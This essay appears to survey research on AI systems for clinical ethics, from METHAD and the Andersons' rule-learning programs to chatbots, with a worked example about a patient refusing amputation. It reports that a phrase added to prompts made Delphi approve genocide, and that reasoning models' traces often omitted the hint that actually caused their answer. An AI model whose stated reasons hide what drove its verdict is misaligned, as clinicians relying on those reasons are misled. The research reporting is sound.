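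Byrnes and Robinson argue, in reply to proposals like METHAD, that seeing the weights does not explain a verdict. If the program advised respecting the boy's refusal, the nurses could learn that autonomy had outweighed benefit. But that is like being told that a football team won because it scored more points. The nurses wanted to know why autonomy should prevail for this boy when it would not for a patient who needed a single dose.

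METHAD's search kept weights that brought the outputs close to the labels, so Byrnes and Robinson go too far in saying that even the programmers could not work out why the program had assigned its weights. But knowing where a number came from gives the nurses no reason to act on it.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues could accept all this, because on their account the people provide the reasons. They also hope that disputing METHAD's weights would reveal the actual reasons behind a committee's decision, but this is more doubtful. A committee that cannot tell what drives its intuitions may simply find an explanation that fits the numbers. That explanation could still be useful, since colleagues can criticise a stated reason even if it came after the decision.

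### How common are the objections?

Benzinger and colleagues searched for every reason that academic papers gave for or against using AI in clinical ethics up to September 2022. They sorted the reasons by the four principles of medical ethics and added a category for explicability, which covers whether people can understand a program's output and hold someone responsible for it. Autonomy came up by far the most often, on both sides. Some writers hoped that software would help unconscious patients get the treatment they would have wanted, while others feared that decisions about these patients would be based on statistics about similar people. Justice came up much less, mostly as a worry that programs would repeat existing biases. Most of the publications did not mention explicability.

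Almost none of the literature discussed how people and programs would work together or which part of the moral work each would do, although such collaboration is a large part of the debate about diagnostic software.

These frequencies do not show which reasons are good, and they partly reflect which programs people had in mind. Most of the reasons came from discussions of METHAD and the Patient Preference Predictor. The Predictor would use data about other people's preferences to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose, so it prompts arguments about autonomy. Four of the five programs in the review were only proposals. Twenty of the 44 publications were commentaries, and only one was based on empirical research.

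That lack of evidence affects what seems to be one of the most common worries, that doctors who use such programs will lose skills. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *Ethical Algorithmic Advice*, expect METHAD to limit the ethical sensitivity that clinicians develop by working through hard cases. Benzinger and colleagues cite Sabatello's fear that AI could undermine the competence of the people involved, and other commentators' hope that it could improve it. Both outcomes are possible, since a student may learn something by challenging METHAD's output, while a tired doctor who copies it into the notes will not.

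Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, call METHAD "a technically sweet solution to a non-problem". The physicist Robert Oppenheimer called the hydrogen bomb "technically sweet", meaning that the work was so attractive to scientists that they would do it first and argue about its use later. Sauerbrei and colleagues complain that METHAD's developers never explained why an AI tool was the right way to help people make ethical decisions.

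The term "non-problem" is unfair to hospitals that have no ethicist. Benzinger and colleagues report that the availability of ethics services varies between countries, and that doctors and nurses who feel unequipped for moral decisions suffer stress, which drives some of them to resign. But the complaint about METHAD still holds, because these hospitals lack people to talk to, and METHAD provides only verdicts. A rural hospital could instead consult an ethicist by video, who could ask the nurse what was worrying her.

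Barwise and Pickering (2022), in *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist*, object that Meier and colleagues defined their problem poorly and paid too little attention to practical constraints. They also question whether the training data were representative and whether anyone can program the ethical framework. They begin by saying that developers of medical AI have to consider the whole process, from design to "integration and governance". Their title is a claim about the programs of 2022, but the need to consider the whole process applies to later programs too, because even one with a perfect score for weighing moral considerations would not do the rest of the ward's work.

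### Is "decision aid" a weaker claim?

METHAD's defenders can avoid many of these objections by calling it a decision aid and leaving the final choice to the doctor. Byrnes and Robinson think this leads to a dilemma. If staff may ignore the program's advice, they will follow it only when they already agree, so asking for it is a waste of time. If they must follow it, nobody can stop its mistakes. A hospital that employed ethicists to check every recommendation would hardly need the program.

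The first half of the dilemma is too quick, because optional advice can rationally change someone's mind. Suppose the surgeon is 60% confident that she should honour the man's refusal. A program that is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with hers, recommends amputating. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, her confidence in honouring the refusal should fall to 33%:

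(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.33

If she had started at 90%, she should still be 75% confident and could reasonably ignore the advice. In both cases, the advice is worth having and she is free to reject it.

However, METHAD does not meet the conditions of this example. Its 75% is a rate of agreement with labels on textbook cases, which may differ from its chance of being right about her patient. Its mistakes are also not independent of hers, because if she ticked "marginally capable" when she already leaned towards operating, a recommendation to operate mostly reflects her own opinion. Byrnes and Robinson make the related point that clinicians have good reason to discount the program's advice because they know much more about the case than they can enter. A human ethicist also depends on what the staff report, but can ask about whatever they left out.

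The surgeon might also give the advice too much weight. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of evidence one sees, however weak. They want programs to support human decisions and never replace them, but they cite Ben Green, who argues in his work on government algorithms that false confidence in human oversight can make a flawed program seem acceptable. A surgeon who makes the final decision is a safeguard only if she can recognise a bad recommendation, and she consulted METHAD because she was unsure. The law would also have to specify who is responsible for the result. In the Relias Media article, Meier asks whether it should be the programmers or the hospital staff, and says that such questions need answers before anyone considers clinical use.

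Calling METHAD a "decision aid" is a weaker claim because it does not require METHAD to resolve anything. But it also implies that people decide better with the program than without it, and METHAD's results do not support that, because the test involved no doctors making decisions. Filling in the form might well help by reminding a surgeon to look for an advance directive and to ask how well the daughter knows her father's wishes, but a paper copy would do this just as well.

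## Did other purpose-built systems come closer?

METHAD's designers trained a network of weights on clinical cases, but other teams have tried different designs. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built programs that learn explicit rules from ethicists' answers. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg want to model how people choose between patients who need the same kidney. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million short moral judgements.

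| Design | What goes in | How it settles a conflict | How its makers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules (MedEthEx, GenEth) | Scores for each duty under two possible actions | A rule about which differences in score are decisive | Five ethicists answered 28 questions |
| Models of people's choices (kidneys) | Facts about two patients | It predicts whom a person would choose, then corrects for errors | No test in the original proposal |
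| Crowd judgements (Delphi) | A short description of an act | It predicts the usual answer | Human raters checked its answers |

### Rules learned from cases

The Andersons and Chris Armen began with Jeremy, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It multiplied how pleasant each result would be by how likely it was, and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they rejected Bentham's theory because it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred Ross's list of duties, but thought that leaving conflicts between duties to the agent's judgement let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They tested the idea of giving such a theory a decision procedure in MedEthEx, the only earlier program METHAD's designers knew of.

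MedEthEx deals only with whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores each option on three duties. Scores for non-maleficence and beneficence run from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the duty is fully satisfied). For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if the worker doubts that it is. A fully autonomous refusal requires enough understanding, no outside pressure, and no inner obstacle such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear.

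Three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal make eighteen possible cases, and the team trained the program on four of them. In the table, each number is the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again, so a negative number is a reason to try again.

| Patient | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
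| Refuses a drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about it | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he is free of cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

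The program learned its rule by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule covering every right answer and no wrong one. The program starts with a rule that counts every action as better than every other, then tightens it by raising the minimum scores an action needs. For the religious patient, requiring an autonomy score of at least 3 is enough. This requirement excludes the wrong answers for the last two patients, because accepting their refusals scores only 2.

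It also excludes the right answer for the man who believed the rumours. The program therefore adds a second clause, under which accepting a refusal is also right if non-maleficence is at least −1 and beneficence is at least −3. The man with cancer fails the first condition and the man with the growth fails the second. The clause also has a condition on autonomy, but accepting a refusal always meets it. Two more clauses, found in the same way, cover the cases in which the worker should try again.

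Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, she should accept it. She should therefore challenge the refusal in seven of the eighteen cases and accept it in the other eleven.

The training cases also show why the team did not simply give each duty a weight. Call the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy n, b and a, and suppose that a program accepts a refusal when the weighted total is positive. To get the religious patient right, it needs

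3a > 4n + 4b

To get the man with cancer right, it needs

2n + 2b > 2a

Doubling the second line gives 4n + 4b > 4a, so 3a would have to exceed 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. But the problem comes partly from the scale, which makes a fully autonomous refusal worth only one point more than a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the same answers as the learned rule in all eighteen cases.

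MedEthEx would advise the surgeon to try again to persuade the man with the infected leg, because his refusal is doubtful and accepting it would probably kill him. That is good advice, and close to what the ward staff did when they chose antibiotics and a second conversation, but it wouldn't help if he kept refusing. Anderson and colleagues limited the program to competent patients and left out forced treatment, so it doesn't cover the choice between amputating against his will and letting him die.

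The team took its answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from its own ethicist. The learned rule covers the fourteen cases not used in training, but Anderson and colleagues do not report asking outside ethicists to judge those cases.

### GenEth and its test

Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned the method into a general tool, GenEth. As an ethicist enters cases from some field and says which action is better in each, the program builds a list of duties. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. Unless one verdict was a mistake, the ethicist has to say how the cases differ, by adding a new feature or using a wider scale for an existing one. This is rather like specifying a principle more narrowly, and the ethicist still has to supply the reason.

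In driving, one of its fields, GenEth learned a rule from six cases for deciding whether a car should take control from its driver. The Andersons summarise it informally as saying that staying in lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

The exact rule is less sensible than the summary. An action is preferable under one clause if it is better for staying in lane, and under another if it is better for preventing harm to people. Neither clause includes the other's condition. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. Steering back is better for staying in lane and not steering back is better for the child, so each is preferable to the other, and GenEth counts them as equally good. One more training case would correct this, and Anderson and Anderson say that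 more cases would refine the rule. But the rule fits all six of its training cases, so checking those could not have revealed the mistake.

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test", inspired by the moral Turing test but without conversation. Ethicists answer multiple-choice questions, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. GenEth's answers matched 123 of their 140 answers (88%) and the majority's answer on every question.

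One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which GenEth was bound to give the answers it had learned. The outside ethicists' replies to those questions still show that the project's ethicist had not taught GenEth eccentric views, but they do not show that the rules work on new cases. Only about eleven of the questions could test that.

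The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the question MedEthEx addresses. Anderson and Anderson reply that autonomous machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive field, and they think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In the journal version of *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2018) again say that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles. This policy is sensible for a robot, but it means GenEth's score, like METHAD's, is little evidence of how well the system handles disputed cases.

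### Too strict, too loose or unpredictable

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan objects that the test counts disagreements regardless of how bad they are. A program that agreed with people 99% of the time would be unacceptable if the other 1% included something monstrous. He also thinks questions such as what to do about a bale of hay in the road are too easy for agreement to be impressive.

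Arvan's main objection is a trilemma about how a machine gets the meanings of moral words. If programmers define "harm" and "autonomy" strictly, the machine will sometimes do things that most people find appalling, because people use these words loosely. If programmers let the machine interpret the words, it may do so in ways that excuse harm. For example, it might treat drivers who look at their phones as having given up their right to protection, and steer into them by preference. If the machine learns from how people behave, it will pick up their faults, and nobody can be sure which ones. Arvan mentions a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist abuse in less than a day.

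Arvan illustrates the first problem with two families who are old friends and are driving side by side. A distracted driver is about to hit the first family's car from behind and cause a pile-up that could kill six people. GenEth could prevent the pile-up by steering the first family's car into the second family's, killing three children, and Arvan thinks it would almost certainly do so.

The published rule doesn't clearly support this prediction. If someone scored the swerve as preventing more harm, one clause would favor swerving and another would favor staying in lane, so the result would again be a tie. The training cases also didn't establish how to score six possible deaths against three certain ones. Arvan is right, though, that nothing on GenEth's list of duties represents friendship or the other driver's negligence. Adding them would require agreement about how much they matter,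 and he doubts that there is any.

The trilemma threatens MedEthEx less. An ethicist can read the answers to all eighteen cases before anyone uses the program, so a strict rule can't produce many surprises. The program's most important term, "fully autonomous", also isn't strict, because the user decides whether it applies. That avoids a mechanical reading but passes Arvan's second problem to the surgeon, who may call a refusal confused because she disagrees with it.

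### Learning from people's choices

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a program that would predict which patient a transplant surgeon would choose to receive a kidney if the surgeon were informed, clear-headed and impartial. One surgeon told them he had been woken at three in the morning and given a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

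They call the method a hybrid because it takes its categories from people and uses machine learning to work out how those people combine them. Programmers who start from general principles instead have to choose between rival moral theories. A program that learns from people's judgements without being given categories needs an enormous amount of data and cannot give reasons that people would recognise.

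The researchers begin by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. They tidy up the list, add others that philosophers have proposed, and check the revised list with new participants. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority thought that race, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. Participants disagreed about whether to count mental health, criminal records and dependent children.

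Participants then choose between pairs of patients in which some features favor one patient and some favor the other. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each one matters, so they infer the weights from the choices. With three features there are three possible conflicts, because any one of them can oppose the other two. With ten there are 511, and with twenty there are 524,287, even without considering how large each difference is. No participant could answer that many questions, so the researchers ask only the most informative ones.

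Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not expect the answers to reduce to fixed weights. For instance, people may see a patient's five children as a reason to give him a kidney, but not if he has been convicted of child abuse. The two researchers hope that machine learning can find such interactions in the data.

The next step is to correct the model for three kinds of error. The researchers would measure ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their choices changed. They would measure confusion by comparing choices between patients who differ in three features with choices between patients who differ in nine. They would reduce bias by hiding features such as race, then check whether otherwise identical Black and white patients had the same chance of a kidney. They took the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans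 would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

This method is attractive because it holds people to standards they already accept. Hardly anyone wants to choose a patient out of ignorance or prejudice. But deciding what counts as an error is sometimes itself a moral judgement. Suppose a participant favours patients with young children when she sees three facts about each patient, but not when she sees nine. She may have overlooked the children, or one of the extra facts may have given her a good reason to disregard them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion can be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. If the program wrongly treats her second answer as confused, it will override a considered judgement.

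The researchers also let participants flip a coin instead of choosing, and suggest that a flip can show that a participant sees no significant difference between the patients. She might also flip because both patients have overwhelming claims and she cannot bear to choose, or because she thinks a lottery is the fairest way to decide. A model that records only the flip cannot distinguish these reasons, and neither can a score of 0.5.

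Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not claim that their program would understand moral judgements or know what is right. If it agreed with the surgeon at three in the morning, he could be more confident, and if it disagreed, he would have a reason to think again or ask for help. That predicting a judgement is different from making one is therefore a weaker objection to their program than to METHAD. But they report no accuracy, even for predicting uncorrected choices. Testing the corrected predictions would be harder, although researchers could at least ask the surgeon again after he had slept and read the charts.

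A later study, published in 2025, gives some reason for caution. Keswani and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, interviewed twenty people about how they decided who should get a kidney. Participants valued the same facts differently, used rules of thumb to simplify the choice, and sometimes changed their minds or lacked confidence in their answers. A simple model could predict many of such a person's choices without representing how she made them, and trying to predict her settled view is of little use if she has not yet formed one.

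### Learning from a crowd

Delphi had a much wider range. A user could type in almost any act, and Delphi would return a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on several existing collections of judgements, many of them made by American crowdworkers, so nobody had to score duties. Delphi disapproved of killing a bear, approved of killing one to save your child, and disapproved of killing one to please your child.

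Delphi's developers reported in 2021 that human raters accepted about 92% of its answers. That was impressive at the time, but many test items described everyday acts on which most people agree, so the figure is mainly evidence that Delphi could predict common opinions, not a measure of its success on dilemmas.

Small changes in wording could also produce wrong answers. Soon after Delphi went online, users found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve even of genocide. A person who understood why saving a child can justify killing a bear would not make that mistake. The bear examples may therefore show only that Delphi had learned which phrases tend to go with approval. Delphi gave no reasons, so its answers did not show which consideration had prevailed.

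Talat and colleagues (2022) criticised the whole project, arguing among other things that crowdworkers' opinions show only what some people think, and that a system trained on them has no authority to tell anyone what is right. Delphi's developers answered that it was a research prototype meant to describe moral judgements, not prescribe them. In the version of their paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, they describe it as a system trained to predict the judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledge its biases and limited awareness of other cultures. That is a reasonable defence of Delphi as research, but it means they are not claiming that Delphi resolves ethical dilemmas.

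### Which design shows the most?

The Andersons' programs give the best evidence that a system can treat a dilemma as a conflict between duties. They keep the duties separate, and anyone can see when one gives way to another. A user can also trace each clause in their rules to the case that produced it. Delphi kept no such record that a user could inspect. The kidney models would keep one, but there is not yet evidence that they treat dilemmas this way.

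That evidence covers a very narrow range. MedEthEx handles one question with two possible answers, and GenEth's test included about eleven new questions in four fields. The most important part of MedEthEx's rule, that a fully autonomous refusal always prevails, comes from ethicists' answer about one religious patient. The program extended their answer to eight other cases. If the surgeon asked why such a refusal should prevail, the program could show her the case, but she would have to ask the ethicists for the reason.

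## Do language models that give reasons meet the objection?

To use METHAD, the surgeon has to reduce her patient to about twenty entries on a form. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, she can describe him in her own words, and mention that he expects to be home by the weekend and that his brother spent his last years in a nursing home. Chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Within seconds, the chatbot would produce several paragraphs of considerations for and against amputating, and perhaps suggest trying antibiotics first.

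Two complaints about METHAD therefore no longer apply in their original form. The surgeon can enter any fact she can put into words, and the program gives reasons, whereas Delphi, also a language model, gave only verdicts. But a program can write out reasons without having reasoned, so it matters how good the reasons are and whether the verdict depended on them.

### ChatGPT compared with METHAD

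Meier compared the two programs. Both apply the principles of Beauchamp and Childress to medical dilemmas, but he finds that they differ considerably in their inputs and outputs, in how well people can interpret them, and in the kinds of mistakes they make.

METHAD turns ratings into a number, while ChatGPT takes prose as input and responds in prose. Prose can include the details of a case, but its wording can also affect the answer.

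METHAD's map is small enough to check by hand, so people can see how the system reached a verdict, although it doesn't give a reason for it. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can follow their calculations in this way. ChatGPT can give reasons for a verdict, but they may not describe how it reached that verdict.

METHAD's best-known mistake was leaning towards treating capable patients against their will, whereas chatbots sometimes make things up. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, Craig Klugman describes asking a chatbot for the top bioethics journals and getting a list that included many that don't exist.

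Meier thinks an ideal adviser would combine the characteristics of both programs. For instance, a chatbot could read the patient's notes and fill in METHAD's form, and the map could then weigh the answers in a way people can inspect. But the chatbot would have to choose between "marginally capable" and "moderately capable", and that choice can decide the recommendation. The chatbot would then be making the hardest moral judgement, and nobody can inspect how it does so.

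### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case;
- judging how important each one is;
- saying why each one matters;
- combining these reasons into an overall judgement;
- recognising what further information would help.

They gave twelve short cases from published datasets to six language models and 22 members of the public, and asked for all five things. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities, and several did better.

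Published cases usually contain little besides the relevant facts, and describe them in words such as "steal" or "lie" that reveal the moral issue. For a second experiment, the researchers made twelve new cases from unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. A case like the surgeon's, written this way, might mention the ward's new curtains and the man's breakfast before his plans for the weekend. The researchers also asked professional philosophers to answer.

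The table shows the estimated chance that an assessor would prefer a model's choice of relevant features to a member of the public's. The percentages are converted from the published log-odds, and a dash means no significant difference.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
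| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |

The models lost every advantage, and three did worse than the public. Claude and Gemini also did worse at judging importance. But no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons for the features it had listed or in combining them into a conclusion. The models' weakness was in noticing the relevant features, which the nurse did on the ward.

Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal", which is a little strong for six models from 2024 and early 2025, three of which still matched the public. The new cases were unfamiliar and also contained more irrelevant detail, so it is unclear whether the models did well earlier because the published cases were in their training data or did badly later because the extra detail misled them. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each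 case, which makes the models' early lead more striking and their later deficit less so.

The philosophers did no better than the public. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday problems. Or perhaps the assessors didn't recognise better moral reasoning, in which case their preferences are also weaker evidence about the models.

Even so, few researchers had tested these abilities. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with reference answers, as METHAD's designers did. Only 33 prompted the models for reasons, three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and one required the model to find the relevant details in a raw stream of information.

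### Changed facts and changed wording

A doctor who understands why she should override a refusal will change her advice if she learns that nobody has refused, but not if someone retells the same story in the third person. Language models have failed in both ways, giving the same advice after a relevant fact changed and different advice when only the wording did.

In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Soffer and colleagues altered decisive details in familiar cases. In one standard case, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, and the usual answer is that doctors should override them. In the altered version the parents have agreed to the transfusion, but some models from the time of OpenAI's o1 still recommended overriding their refusal. A few examples can't show how often this happens.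 But if a model explains at length why doctors should override a refusal that nobody has made, its reasons apply to the standard case, not the case it was given.

Some evidence suggests that later models do better. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that their recommendations responded to substantive changes in the morally relevant content of a case.

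van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested for the opposite mistake. They took 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite each one in several ways while keeping the conflict the same. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged who was at fault.

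Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than expected, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. But changing the point of view altered 24.3%. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. Verdicts under different structured instructions agreed only 67.6% of the time.

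Some of this is reasonable. Someone who tells a story about her own quarrel may leave out what she did wrong, so it can make sense to read a first-person account more sceptically. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites psychological experiments suggesting that irrelevant things, such as background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls, can affect people's moral judgements too. But the quarrel is the same whether the judge has to explain himself before or after he gives his verdict.

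Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In a follow-up with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias that people did not share. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I amputate?" and "Should we leave the leg alone?" The researchers compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

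### Cases that divide doctors

Chandak and colleagues also studied disputed cases. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model, and doctors rejected or revised many of the drafts. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. When 25 doctors voted, neither option won more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50 dilemmas.

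Each model's answers were much less divided. When the researchers put each case to each model ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent when the doctors were split. This doesn't show that the models are more dogmatic than doctors, because each doctor answered only once and might also have repeated the same answer if asked ten times. The concern is that one chatbot would apply the same priorities to every patient who used it, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities.

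To find out what those priorities were, the researchers recorded whether each option promoted a principle (+1), violated it (−1) or did neither (0). They then looked for the weights that best explained a model's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w × (score of option 1 − score of option 2)

The sum runs over the four principles, and w is the weight of each. Suppose that amputating promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and that leaving the man alone does the reverse. The differences are then +2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. If the weights are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the model chooses amputation half the time. If autonomy weighs 0.5 more than beneficence, the log-odds are −1 and the model chooses amputation 27% of the time.

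By this measure, most of the models fell within the range of the doctors' priorities. But the formula is another sum with fixed weights, so it can't show whether a model, for example, gave a refusal less weight when the patient was delirious. The scores are also debatable, since doctors who rescored the cases agreed with one another only 59% of the time about how an option bore on a principle.

The models have one advantage over METHAD here. Chandak and colleagues found that the models often acknowledged values on both sides before choosing. The surgeon can learn from a written answer whether both considerations are trivial or both are grave, which she can't learn from a score of 0.5. The answer can also include a reminder that she will owe the man an explanation.

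If every model reached the same verdict, that might suggest that there was a right answer and they had found it. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 very short cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. On average, a pair of models agreed 79% of the time. All five agreed in 32 of the 59 cases that they all answered. Llama was often the only one to disagree, and the other four agreed in 45 of the 59 cases, or 76%.

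The researchers set no correct answers, so these figures don't measure accuracy. But the models answered the same yes-or-no questions, so if a case had a right answer, two models that disagreed on it couldn't both be right. The median confidence the models reported ranged from 0.75 for Claude to 0.95 for Gemini.

### How good are the reasons?

People tend to like the moral explanations that language models write. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults read moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without being told which was which, and rated GPT-4's better on almost every measure. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The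 Ethicist", a newspaper column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

GPT-4 therefore did well on a comparison similar to the one Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. But Arnold and Scheutz's objection that such tests reward imitation applies here too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

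Experts can judge answers more strictly if they decide beforehand what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about them. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least twenty for each scenario, and weighted them from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (critically important). For the man with the infected leg, one criterion might be that the answer connects his talk of going home with his capacity to refuse.

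The criteria mostly apply to the "thinking trace", the working that many recent models write before they answer. Another language model marks the responses, and its marks match those of human markers fairly well. The table gives the share of criteria that each of five models from 2025 met.

| Model | Identifying what matters | Weighing it logically | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 51.5% | 84.6% |
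| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6% | 57.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 83.9% |

The fourteen models averaged 47.9% on logical weighing. (The paper's text gives 41.5%, but the individual scores support the higher figure.) The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at the skill that matters in a dilemma, explaining how one consideration bears on another.

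The ranking of the models is less informative because a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. Companies such as OpenAI and Google usually publish only a summary of the reasoning trace, while Qwen and DeepSeek publish all of it. Length may also be why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company.

But this kind of marking avoids the main fault of METHAD's evaluation. In thirty of the scenarios, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). A model therefore can't earn marks just by reaching the expected verdict. A model that does well has written something experts would recognise as moral reasoning, which METHAD can't do.

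### Did the reasons produce the verdict?

Each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation that follows a verdict can't have produced that verdict. Mitsuyama and colleagues asked for the verdict before the explanation, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did in their standard test.

Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared the models' justifications in seven of the cases where all five had answered no. In two of the seven, the justifications differed materially, which an ethicist who scored only the verdicts would have missed.

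A model produces its thinking trace before its verdict, so the trace could have influenced the verdict. But the trace may leave out what determined the verdict. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the rest, the trace gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had caused.

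The questions in that experiment were factual, not moral. *MoReBench* has the nearest equivalent for moral questions, though the two measures are not very similar. Once scores were adjusted for length, models with better traces tended to write better final answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and could be due to chance. The correlation also compares models' overall performance, so it doesn't show whether any particular verdict followed from its trace.

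Suppose the surgeon mentions to a chatbot that the head of surgery wants to operate. The chatbot recommends amputating, and explains that a patient who gets the year wrong probably can't weigh a decision like this one. The remark about her boss may have changed the recommendation, but she couldn't tell that from the explanation. She could find out only by deleting the remark and asking again, preferably several times.

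People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. A committee member may talk about the patient's dignity when she is really worried about a lawsuit. It would be unfair to require more of a chatbot than of her, and often it doesn't matter whether the stated reason is the real one. If the chatbot points out that the man's confusion about the date bears on his capacity, the surgeon can check that herself, and the point is a good one regardless of how the chatbot arrived at it.

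Whether the chatbot's stated reason influenced its verdict matters when the surgeon has to rely on the chatbot without checking. If a colleague says she would override this refusal because of the fever, and that really is her reason, the surgeon can expect her to respect the refusal once the fever has gone. If the chatbot's stated reason had no influence on its verdict, the surgeon can't use that reason to predict what the chatbot will recommend tomorrow.

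### BAIA and chatbots on the ward

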